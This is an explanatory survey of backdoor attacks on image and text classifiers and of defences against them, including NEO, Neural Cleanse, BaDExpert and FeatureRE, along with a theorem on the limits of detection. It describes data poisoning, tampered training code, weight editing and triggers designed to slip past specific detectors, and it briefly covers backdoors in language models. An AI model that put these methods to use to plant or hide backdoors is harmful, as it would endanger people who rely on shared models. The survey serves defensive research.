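# Model-agnostic backdoor defences, and whether a poisoned model can pass them while keeping its clean accuracy

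## Backdoors, clean accuracy and attack success

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works as its users expect on all other inputs. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses on a face or a name in a film review. Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker usually wants the classifier to put inputs containing the trigger into one particular wrong class, called the target class.

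Backdoors are a problem because few people make a model entirely by themselves. Training is expensive, so they use data from the internet, rent a cloud service to do the training, or download a finished model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that any third party can publish a model without restriction on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Researchers have proposed many defences, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on them. A model-agnostic defence is meant to work whatever the model's architecture or origin. To judge whether a backdoored model can get past such defences and still do its ordinary job about as well as a clean one, we first need to define "about as well" and decide how to measure it.

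### BadNets and the stop sign

Most later work goes back to the stop sign example in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network. The customer specifies the architecture and gets back the weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes). The customer then runs one check, accepting the model if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed figure. A dishonest trainer therefore has to reach that figure while making the network misbehave whenever the trigger is present.

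Gu and colleagues built a backdoored network for US traffic signs, using 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network scored 89.3% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, and classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

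The averages somewhat understate the attack's effect on clean accuracy. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. A customer who checked accuracy class by class might have become suspicious. On the easier task of reading handwritten digits, the attack reduced clean accuracy much less. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, using a single bright pixel as the trigger, and clean error never rose by more than 0.17 points.

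The attacker planted these backdoors by altering a share of the training examples, known as the poison rate. In the digit experiments, a higher rate made the backdoor more reliable but lowered clean accuracy. A rate of 10% was enough for the attack to work. The traffic-sign backdoor also survived retraining for a new task, classifying Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images, compared with 72.7% for one without the backdoor, and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

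### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can poison the training data, alter the training process, or alter the weights of a finished model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) observe in their survey *Backdoor Learning* that attackers gain control and defenders lose it as users hand over more of the work.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker controls some of the training examples and nothing else. The victim still trains the model, so the defender can inspect the whole data set, the training run and the finished weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that a few poisoned examples can be enough. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the existing training data of a face recognition system, and added around 50 images to a set of about 600,000, a poison rate below 0.01%. The system then identified more than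 90% of the faces carrying the trigger as the person the attacker had chosen.

The defender therefore has the poisoned images, but they make up only one image in 12,000. Wrong labels are one clue, since a face labelled with someone else's name looks like a mistake, but some attackers leave every label correct. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) says that these "clean-label" attacks typically need more poisoned examples but make more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do.

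**Altered training.** The attacker controls the training procedure. If a cloud service does the training, the customer sees only the finished model. The malicious code can also be in a software library that victims run on their own machines. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies this second case. The attacker changes the code that computes the loss, the error score that training reduces, but never sees the data, the training run or the resulting model. The paper tests the attack on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy was 65.3% with or without the tampering. The tampered network classified 99% of images with a nine-pixel pattern as "hen", compared with 0% for the untampered network.

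A defender in this position will find no poisoned images in the stored data set, because the malicious code creates them during training. The defender can, however, inspect the code itself. The tampered run also takes more time and memory, but this is a weaker clue because only someone who already knows how much the run should use will notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that the automatic tests in three popular code repositories checked the shape of the loss but never its value.

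An attacker can add a backdoor by editing the weights of a trained model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this without a training run or the training data, using only a few samples of similar inputs. Across four image data sets and four architectures, their edited models lost at most about 3% in accuracy and classified at least 96% of triggered images as the target class.

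A defender who downloads the model has full access, meaning they can read all the weights and internal activations, while one who uses it through a web interface has query-only access, meaning they can only submit inputs and see outputs. Neither has a training set to examine, and searching one for odd examples would not help, because no poisoned examples ever existed.

NIST also lists backdoors built into the architecture, which require access to the model's design. A customer who specified the architecture would probably notice such a backdoor.

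### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers usually grant the defender one more thing, a trusted set of clean examples that played no part in training. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature. With such a set the defender can measure the first of these two quantities, and an attacker or researcher who knows the trigger can measure both:

clean accuracy = (clean test inputs classified correctly) ÷ (all clean test inputs)

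attack success rate = (triggered test inputs classified as the target class) ÷ (all triggered test inputs)

The attack success rate should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, since assigning them to that class is correct. If they are included and there are ten equally common classes, a clean model scores about 10%. The attack success rate should also be compared with that of a clean model. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, a director's name triggered a model to rate film reviews as positive. The backdoored model rated 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, but the clean model already rated 53% of them as positive because there were only two classes. Some triggers also make clean models misclassify inputs. The formulas for clean accuracy and attack success rate both assume that each input has one correct class, so clean accuracy has to be defined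 differently for a model that generates text.

Choudhary and colleagues state what a backdoored classifier must achieve as two conditions. Suppose that an honest classifier errs on clean inputs with probability below ε. Let g be the backdoored classifier, x a random input with true class y, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the target class. Then:

Pr[g(x) ≠ y] ≤ ε + c

Pr[g(T(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε_atk, for inputs with y ≠ t

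The first condition is that error on clean inputs is at most a small amount c above normal. The second is that all but a small fraction ε_atk of triggered inputs are classified as the target class. The acceptable value of c depends on the model, since the loss in accuracy has to be too small for its users to notice. This loss varies a good deal between published attacks. The table gives some measured results. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

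| Experiment | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues: traffic signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Gu and colleagues: traffic signs, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov: ImageNet, one pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov: film reviews, a name | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |
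| Choudhary and colleagues: CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Choudhary and colleagues: CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |

In every row but the last, clean accuracy rises or falls by less than a point. In the last row, the ResNet-18 model, an older type of image network, loses 8.5 points, and a buyer who expected 87% clean accuracy would reject it.

A worked example shows why a small loss is so hard to catch. Take 10,000 clean test images in ten equally common classes. A clean model gets 9,400 right, or 94.0%, and a poisoned one gets 9,380, or 93.8%. A test set is only a sample, and another 10,000 images would have given slightly different scores. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

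√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0024,

or about 0.24 percentage points. The gap between the models is 0.2 points, less than the uncertainty in either score alone. For the difference between two scores from separate samples the standard error is larger still, about 0.34 points. The accuracy test cannot separate these models. To stretch the gap to two standard errors would take roughly 115,000 test images for each.

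Running both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images that exactly one model classifies correctly affect the result. But this requires a clean twin of the suspect model, and a user who has one can use it instead. Unpoisoned models also differ from one another. When Choudhary and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, the clean accuracy of the unpoisoned models had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the architecture and data set. A gap of 0.2 points, even if measured perfectly, would therefore not be evidence of tampering.

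With the trigger added to the 9,000 images outside the target class, the poisoned model assigns 97% of them (8,730) to the target class. The clean model assigns about 60, assuming the trigger has no effect on it and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Anyone who has the trigger can therefore tell the two models apart with a handful of images, while a user without it can only look for the poisoned model's 20 extra mistakes in 10,000 images.

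### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs altered so that a model misreads them. Unlike the backdoors in *BadNets*, which a dishonest trainer planted, they work on models nobody has tampered with. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes such an attack on a real stop sign. The researchers computed a pattern of black and white stickers, put it on the sign, and got the wrong answer they wanted in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models".

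A backdoor attacker creates a weakness in the model and can choose an ordinary Post-it as the trigger, whereas someone making an adversarial example has to find an existing weakness, which determines what the stickers look like. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov see little benefit in a backdoor whose trigger is a patch of pixels that works on any image, because adversarial patches have the same effect without any change to the model. They see more advantage in backdoors whose trigger can be as small as one pixel and whose hidden behaviour can be more complex than a single wrong answer. One of their models counted the faces in a photograph with 87% accuracy, but when a particular pixel was off, it identified four chosen individuals instead, with 62% accuracy.

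A backdoor may not require the attacker to alter an input. In the sentiment experiment, the trigger was a mention of a film director, and the reviews containing it came from ordinary people. NIST states that backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test data, which fits patches and stickers but not a trigger that strangers supply unprompted.

Backdoors and adversarial examples call for partly different remedies. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a model with a mathematical guarantee that small input changes cannot alter its answer is also safe from backdoors whose triggers are equally small. The guarantee does not cover triggers such as a name in a review or a physical object in a scene. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a problem even if adversarial examples were solved, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of an input and treat inputs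 with those features differently.

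## What makes a defence model-agnostic

The accuracy check in *BadNets* needs only a set of labelled images and works on any classifier, so in one sense it is as model-agnostic as a test can be. It also misses the backdoor. A better defence has to look for something other than lost accuracy, and people who call such a defence model-agnostic may mean any of four things:

1. It is query-only: it needs the model's outputs but not its weights.
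2. It is architecture-independent: it works as well on a vision transformer as on an older image network.
3. It is origin-independent: it works whether the attacker poisoned the data, altered the training or edited the finished weights.
4. It is attack-independent: it works whatever the trigger looks like and whatever the trigger makes the model do.

A defence can have some of these properties without the others. Attack-independence is by far the hardest to achieve, because the model is fixed while the attacker can choose a new trigger after reading about the defence.

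### How NEO finds a trigger

Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, presented NEO, a defence that runs alongside an image classifier in use and checks each image as it arrives. They call NEO "model agnostic" because it needs no knowledge of the classifier's internal structure. It is based on the idea that covering the trigger should restore the correct answer.

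NEO makes its cover the dominant colour of the image, which is unlikely to come from a small trigger. If the colours matched, as with a yellow patch over a yellow square trigger, the backdoor would still work. To find the dominant colour, NEO sorts the pixels into three clusters by colour and takes the centre of the largest cluster.

NEO then places a block of this colour at random positions on the image, 400 in the experiments, and has the model classify each version. If the predicted class changes, the block may have covered a trigger or something the model legitimately needs, such as the digits on a speed-limit sign.

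To tell these cases apart, NEO cuts out the part of the original image that the block covered and pastes it onto a set of clean images in the same position. A real trigger will change the model's answer on most of them, while a piece of an ordinary sign will change few. NEO confirms a backdoor if the share of changed answers exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the defender pastes random pieces of clean images onto 1,000 others, repeats this ten times, and picks a value well above the share of answers that change by accident. Once NEO has confirmed a trigger, it reuses that position, so each later image needs only one covered version. For a triggered image, NEO returns the model's answer on the covered version.

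Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on three backdoored models. Each received 450 clean images and 50 triggered ones in random order.

| Model | Triggered images detected | False alarms before pasting step | False alarms after pasting step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 38 of 50 (76%) | 15 of 450 | 8 of 450 (1.8%) |
| Faces | 43 of 50 (86%) | 39 of 450 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

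The paper reports an average detection rate of about 88% (the plain mean of the three rates is 87.3%). The pasting step was most useful on faces, where it removed all 39 false alarms without losing a detection. On traffic signs it removed seven false alarms but also lost two correct detections. All three models had backdoors, so the experiment did not measure how often NEO raises an alarm on a clean model.

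Recovering the correct label was harder for NEO than detecting the trigger. On 547 stop signs with the yellow square, NEO raised accuracy from 5.5% to 74.2%, compared with 92.1% on the same signs without the square. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) attributes NEO's loss of accuracy to blocks that hide the main feature of the image.

NEO's running time also varies a great deal. Udeshi and colleagues report a time as low as 4.4 milliseconds per image on the digit model, with a triggered image early in the stream. On the traffic-sign model, when the first triggered image came 80% of the way through, 500 images took more than nine hours. NEO repeats the full search on every image until it finds a trigger, so on a clean model it would keep doing so indefinitely.

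NEO works only when the trigger appears in roughly the same place each time and fits inside a square that takes up a small part of the image (at most 10% in the paper's analysis of the search). Udeshi and colleagues state that NEO is not designed for triggers spread across an image.

Udeshi and colleagues also found an attack that got past their original version of NEO. Its trigger worked mainly on images of one class, such as cars. NEO pasted suspect patches onto images of every class, and most of these did not react, so it failed to confirm the backdoor. The modified version pastes each patch only onto images of the class that the model chose once the block was in place. It detected 100% of the triggered digits and 91% of the triggered CIFAR-10 photographs. They point out that the modified NEO needs no knowledge of the attacker's strategy. That is true of running it, but they made the change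 because they knew which attack had succeeded.

### Defences with only some of the properties

NEO uses only the model's answers. At least for image classifiers, it does not depend on the model's architecture or on how the backdoor got in, but it does depend on the type of attack.

Query-only access does not guarantee the other properties. Some query-only detectors learn from example models what the outputs of a backdoored model look like. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *ArcGen* that two of these detectors do little better than guessing on some architectures missing from the examples.

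*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works on a model of any origin but needs access to its weights. The defender copies the suspect model and briefly trains the copy on a small set of clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy loses its accuracy on the ordinary task but keeps the backdoor. If the copy still gives a new input the same label as the original does, the backdoor is the likely reason. The full method also uses a second copy, trained on correct labels, in which the backdoor is weaker.

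Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert on CIFAR-10 against nine attacks made during model development and three that alter a finished model. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. BaDExpert averaged 99.0%, and more than 98% on each of two other architectures. They then designed an attack against BaDExpert, optimising the trigger so that the copy would not respond to it. The score fell to 87.0%, but this attack was also weaker, succeeding 73.5% of the time before any defence.

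*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that doesn't even query the model. It cleans each image before the user sends it to the model, so it does the same thing whatever the model's architecture or origin. But it has a separate stage for each of three kinds of trigger: patches that replace pixels, patterns blended across the whole image, and faint changes that a little noise destroys. The query-only method DeBackdoor also starts from a list of possibilities, since it searches a large set of candidate triggers that includes patches and blended patterns, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025).

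A defender can gain some independence from the type of attack by giving up other properties. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) discusses a method by Levine and Feizi that combines many classifiers, so that changing up to a fixed number of training examples provably cannot change the answer. The guarantee holds for any trigger, but the defender has to train the model, and the method can guard against only a limited number of poisoned examples without losing too much accuracy.

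| Defence | Query-only | Architecture-independent | Origin-independent | Attack-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | yes | yes | yes | no: needs a small trigger in a steady position |
| Learned detectors tested by Yang and colleagues | yes | no | depends on the example models | depends on the example models |
| BaDExpert | no: needs the weights | yes, on those tested | yes | no: weaker against a tailored attack |
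| BDFirewall | yes, without queries | yes | yes | no: covers three kinds of trigger |
| Levine and Feizi's method | no: the defender trains the model | yes | no | yes, up to a fixed number of poisoned examples |

### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

None of these defences detects every attack, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that a better one would. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proved that attack-independent detection is impossible for all but very simple kinds of data. The practical implications depend on how the paper defines the problem.

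They treat detection as guessing the result of a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, all N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀. If it lands tails, each example comes from a different distribution P_b with probability γ, and from P₀ otherwise. The attacker chooses P_b, and γ is the poison rate. Somebody then trains a model in the usual way, and the detector has to work out how the coin landed. Its error is

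R = ½ × (false alarm rate) + ½ × (miss rate)

Guessing has an error of 0.5. If a detector's error is R, its detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by 1 − 2R, so an error of 0.1 means a gap of 80 percentage points.

A detector counts as having error α only if its error is at most α for every pair of P₀ and P_b under consideration. Every detector would fail if the pairs included poisoned data almost identical to clean data, so Pichler and colleagues require a minimum difference between P₀ and P_b. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. The theorem covers all pairs at a distance of at least 1 − β, so β = 0.5 means a distance of at least 0.5.

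The paper compares four types of detector, in order of increasing knowledge:

- Type 0 has the trained model and some clean examples. Somebody who downloads a model is in this position.
- Type 1 has the training set itself and some clean examples.
- Type 2 has the training set and knows the clean distribution P₀ exactly.
- Type 3 has the training set and knows both P₀ and P_b.

A detector given both distributions can calculate how probable the training set is with and without the attack, and choose the likelier explanation. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other rule has a lower error. But this detector needs information about what the attacker did, so an attack-independent defence can be Type 2 at best. Any limit on Type 2 also applies to Types 0 and 1, because a Type 2 detector could train the model and generate clean examples itself, then follow the same procedure as either type.

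### How much data an attack-independent detector needs

Let |X| be the number of different training examples that could exist. Pichler and colleagues proved that a Type 2 detector can have error α only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) )

When |X| is large, one term outweighs all the others and the bound is very close to

N ≥ √( β |X| ln(1/(2α)) )

Take black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the standard handwritten digits. Each of the 784 pixels has two possible values, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 1.02 × 10²³⁶ possible images. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 and

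N ≥ √(0.5 × 1.02 × 10²³⁶ × 1.61) ≈ 9 × 10¹¹⁷

The detector would need about 10¹¹⁸ training examples. The real data set has 60,000. (This ignores the labels. Allowing ten possible labels for each image would roughly triple the requirement.)

Making the poisoned data less like the clean data hardly helps. With β = 0.001, a distance of at least 0.999, the bound for the same images is still above 10¹¹⁶. At that setting, Pichler and colleagues calculated a minimum of 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples for CIFAR-10 and 10⁹ for Adult, a table of census records. The minimum dropped to tens only for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no finite training set is enough for a detector to do better than guessing on every allowed pair. More clean examples do not help either, because the bound holds even for a detector with perfect knowledge of the clean distribution.

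The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose every possible image is equally likely in clean data, so the images look like static. The attacker secretly makes a random list containing a fraction β of all possible images and takes the poisoned examples only from this list. Each poisoned image looks exactly like clean static on its own, so the only clue is that images from a shorter list start to repeat sooner. In a group of 23 people, two probably share one of 365 birthdays. Similarly, repeats from the attacker's list become likely once the training set has roughly √(β|X|) examples, where |X| is the number of possible images. With far fewer examples, the detector has almost no evidence of poisoning, and there must be some list that it misses.

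When |X| is small enough, detection does become possible. The detector can count how often each possible example occurs and compare the counts with what P₀ predicts. Pichler and colleagues show that this gives a detector with error α whenever

α > 2|X| exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|² )

With only ten possible examples, a poison rate of 10%, and the same α and β as before, about 106,000 training examples are enough.

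### What the theorem leaves open

According to the theorem, every detector misses some attack, but there may be no single attack that escapes every detector. Pichler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem where a classifier learns to separate two classes of points on a plane. The detector projects the training points onto a particular line and checks whether the projections are distributed as expected. An attacker who knows the line can move and relabel half of the 150 points without changing the distribution along it. The attack then passes the test (p = 0.24), even though the classifier has learned a different boundary. A test along the vertical axis would have easily exposed this attack, but an attacker who expected that test could have prepared for it.

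Two of the premises favour the attacker. First, the clean data can be anything, including static. Real photographs are a tiny, highly structured part of all possible images, and a defender may be able to use that structure. Second, the poisoned data only has to differ from the clean data. It does not have to teach the model anything, so the random lists in the proof might make useless backdoors. An attacker who needs a high attack success rate has fewer choices, and the theorem does not establish how many of these are undetectable.

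Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific settings and that published defences have shown this. They conclude that a detector must be "adversary-aware", meaning that it makes assumptions about the attack or the data. They derive a similar bound for defences that, like NEO, judge individual inputs.

Pichler and colleagues also connect backdoor detection to out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising unfamiliar data after seeing only ordinary data. A Type 1 detector faces this problem because it tests whether a training set came from the same source as its clean examples. They prove that, for a given family of pairs of clean and poisoned distributions, a detector with only clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the attack if and only if out-of-distribution detection is learnable. Learnable means that, with enough clean data, the error gets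 as close as we like to the lowest possible for every pair in the family.

A defence's prospects therefore depend on which families are learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even if ordinary and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, but is learnable if they are always at least some fixed distance apart. If the ordinary data also stays within a region of limited size, one can know in advance how many examples the learner needs.

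These last results concern single inputs, so they apply most directly to defences that screen inputs. A one-pixel trigger, like the one Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used on ImageNet, barely changes an image, so a defender cannot count on a wide gap between clean and triggered images, though the activations they produce inside the model may differ widely. The scanner TRODO uses unfamiliar images differently, measuring how much a perturbation changes the model's confidence score on them. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which describes TRODO, also considers attackers who train the model to make that change smaller.

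### Every working defence assumes a sign

A working defence has to assume some measurable difference between backdoored and clean models or inputs, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". The hat is a trigger, but it is also an ordinary object that some cats might wear. Even a model trained on the original images can answer "tennis ball" when one is added to a photograph. Without further assumptions, a defender has no basis for treating the hat as an attack but not the tennis ball.

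Many defences, including NEO and Neural Cleanse, assume something about the shape or size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse reconstructs small triggers. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 3.9%, but left that of a pattern blended over the whole image at 90.5%. STRIP, which perturbs an input and checks whether the model's output stays unusually constant, also failed against some of the less conspicuous triggers. In Xie and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10, each of the eight defences tested alongside BaDExpert left at least one of the 12 attacks with a success rate above 20%.

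Other defences rely on poisoned and clean training examples forming separate groups in the model's activations. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows this can prevent the separation. Others rely on the poisoned examples not helping the model with clean data, but attacks with correct labels can violate this assumption. Levine and Feizi's method instead relies on the clean data containing plenty of examples of the features that the model uses, but many useful features are rare.

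Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, an assumption that would be harder for an attacker to get around. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output when the training set gains one more example with that feature. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's. This ties what the defence looks for to the success of the attack, but the defender needs the training set and a lot of computation. To measure the strength of one red square on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, although their practical algorithm uses an approximation.

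An assumption about how the backdoor was inserted can also help the defender. Kaneko (2026) studied backdoors in which the model can learn the rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples (*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). If training on those examples taught the model the rule, the same training can teach it to the defender's model. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was computationally hard to learn.

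Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor, and many defenders have no triggered examples to learn from. It also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, so a defence meant to work regardless of how a backdoor was introduced cannot rely on it.

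## Tests that search a finished model for a trigger

A defender can try to work out the trigger from the finished model alone. For a given class, the defender searches for a change that, applied to any input, makes the model answer with that class. This is called trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion in many papers, and it is origin-independent because it examines only the finished model.

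Finding an input change that makes a model give a particular output proves little on its own, because a big enough picture of a stop sign will make even a clean classifier output "stop". The best-known early method used the size of the change to judge whether a model had a backdoor.

### Short routes to the target class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier as dividing the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class. In a clean model, a single fixed change that moves images from every other class into the same region usually has to be large. A backdoor makes a smaller change sufficient, because adding the trigger moves these images into the target class.

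Let δᵢ be the size of the smallest change that sends inputs from all other classes to class i. Let t be the target class and |T| the size of the trigger. The assumption is that

δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ, for every other class i

The left half is true of any trigger that works on all inputs. The trigger is a change that sends everything to class t, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. The right half is a guess that attackers will keep their triggers small. They have a reason to, since people notice large triggers, but they don't have to.

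### How Neural Cleanse searches

Neural Cleanse needs full access to the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images. It describes a candidate trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far that colour replaces the original. An image x with the trigger becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Fractions in the mask let the search adjust it gradually, as gradient descent requires, instead of switching whole pixels on and off. For a suspected target class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the m and Δ that minimise

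ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's output, and the loss ℓ is small when the model answers t. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a mask that fully replaces a 4 × 4 square has size 16.

Without the penalty λ|m|, the search could succeed by replacing the whole image with a picture of class t. A larger λ gives a smaller mask but leaves more images classified as before. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class t.

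The defender does not know the target class, so Neural Cleanse repeats the search for each class, producing ten masks for a ten-class model.

### The outlier rule

The last step is to decide whether one mask is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse compares the masks from one model with each other, so the defender does not need a clean twin. Suppose the ten masks have these sizes:

20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110

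1. The median is 100.
2. The distances from the median are 80, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10.
3. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.
4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 7.4. For normally distributed data, this scaled deviation equals the standard deviation.
5. Each mask's score is its distance from the median divided by 7.4.

The smallest mask scores 80 ÷ 7.4 ≈ 10.8. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and scores above 2, so it reports a backdoor with this class as the target. The next smallest mask, 90, scores only 1.3.

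The standard deviation would have worked less well because the outlying mask inflates it. For these ten sizes it is about 26, which would give the smallest mask a score of only 2.8. One extreme value barely changes the median absolute deviation.

### What Neural Cleanse caught

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models. They trained four themselves, for digits, German traffic signs and two face recognition tasks, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognition models from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7%. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. Two of the six came from the same clean model, so there were only five clean models, too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

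In a face model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the real target and 23 classes that the attack had not targeted. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 29 classes would have masks small enough to be flagged by chance, but none did in the clean version of the model.

A reconstructed trigger is often smaller than the original. On digits, the mask had size 12, compared with 16 for the attacker's square. In one of the borrowed face models, the mask had size 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and was in a different part of the image. The model had learned to react to more than the attacker's exact pattern, and the size penalty favoured the most compact version.

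A reconstructed trigger can help repair a model even if it is inexact. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed triggers to some clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained each model briefly. The original triggers then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

Searching all 1,283 classes of the face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping the search early for all but the most promising classes and a random comparison sample cut the time to 1.3 hours.

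### Triggers that weaken the sign

Neural Cleanse can miss large triggers. In the ten-mask example, a mask scores above 2 and is flagged only if its size is below about 85, so a model whose trigger needs a mask of 90 would pass. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoor when the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. On the face model, it could still find triggers covering 39% of the image, because getting one face classified as another without the backdoor took larger changes than it did for traffic signs.

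If five of the ten classes are targets and their masks shrink to 20 while the rest stay at 100 or more, the median drops to 60 and the scaled deviation rises to about 59. The small masks then score 0.7. In practice, Neural Cleanse handled up to three target classes out of ten on digits and became unreliable above eight out of 43 on traffic signs. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, point out that separate attackers could create several target classes by poisoning the same web-scraped data.

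The rule cannot work on a model with only two classes, because the two mask sizes are always equally far from their median. Both masks therefore score 1 ÷ 1.4826 ≈ 0.67, however small one of them is.

**Source-specific triggers.** Some triggers work on images of only one class, like the one that got past the original NEO. No short route then works from every class, so even the left half of the inequality fails. The defender can instead search for a route from each class to every other class, and Wang and colleagues caught a source-specific backdoor on digits this way. But 43 classes require 1,806 searches instead of 43. At the same speed per search, the face model would take about nine months.

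A colour filter used as a trigger changes every pixel, so no small mask can reproduce it. An attack called WaNet slightly warps the image, which changes the pixels differently in each picture, so no fixed mask and pattern of any size can reproduce it.

### Searching inside the model

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for a property shared by spread-out triggers and small patches. A trigger that works on every image has to override the rest of the picture. The researchers examined activations in the last convolutional layer of six backdoored networks, which represents fairly abstract features. In each network, triggered images produced nearly the same values on a small group of neurons, regardless of the rest of the image.

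Their method, FeatureRE, searches for such a group. The mask m now selects neurons instead of pixels, and t holds the values those neurons take when the trigger is present. The activations a that match on the selected neurons form a flat slice of activation space, a hyperplane:

H = { a : m·a = m·t }

At the same time, FeatureRE trains a second network, F, to add a trigger to clean images. The search has four requirements:

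- Setting the selected neurons to t should make the model answer with the suspected target class.
- F(x) should stay close to the original image x.
- The selected neurons should vary little from one triggered image to another.
- The mask should cover only a small part of the layer, 5% by default.

FeatureRE flags the model if the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 80% of images. This is a fixed threshold, so an attacker cannot defeat it by infecting enough classes to shift a median.

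The table compares FeatureRE with K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse that also searches for a mask and pattern in the image. Each row covers 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. K-Arm raised no false alarms, and FeatureRE raised one in each row.

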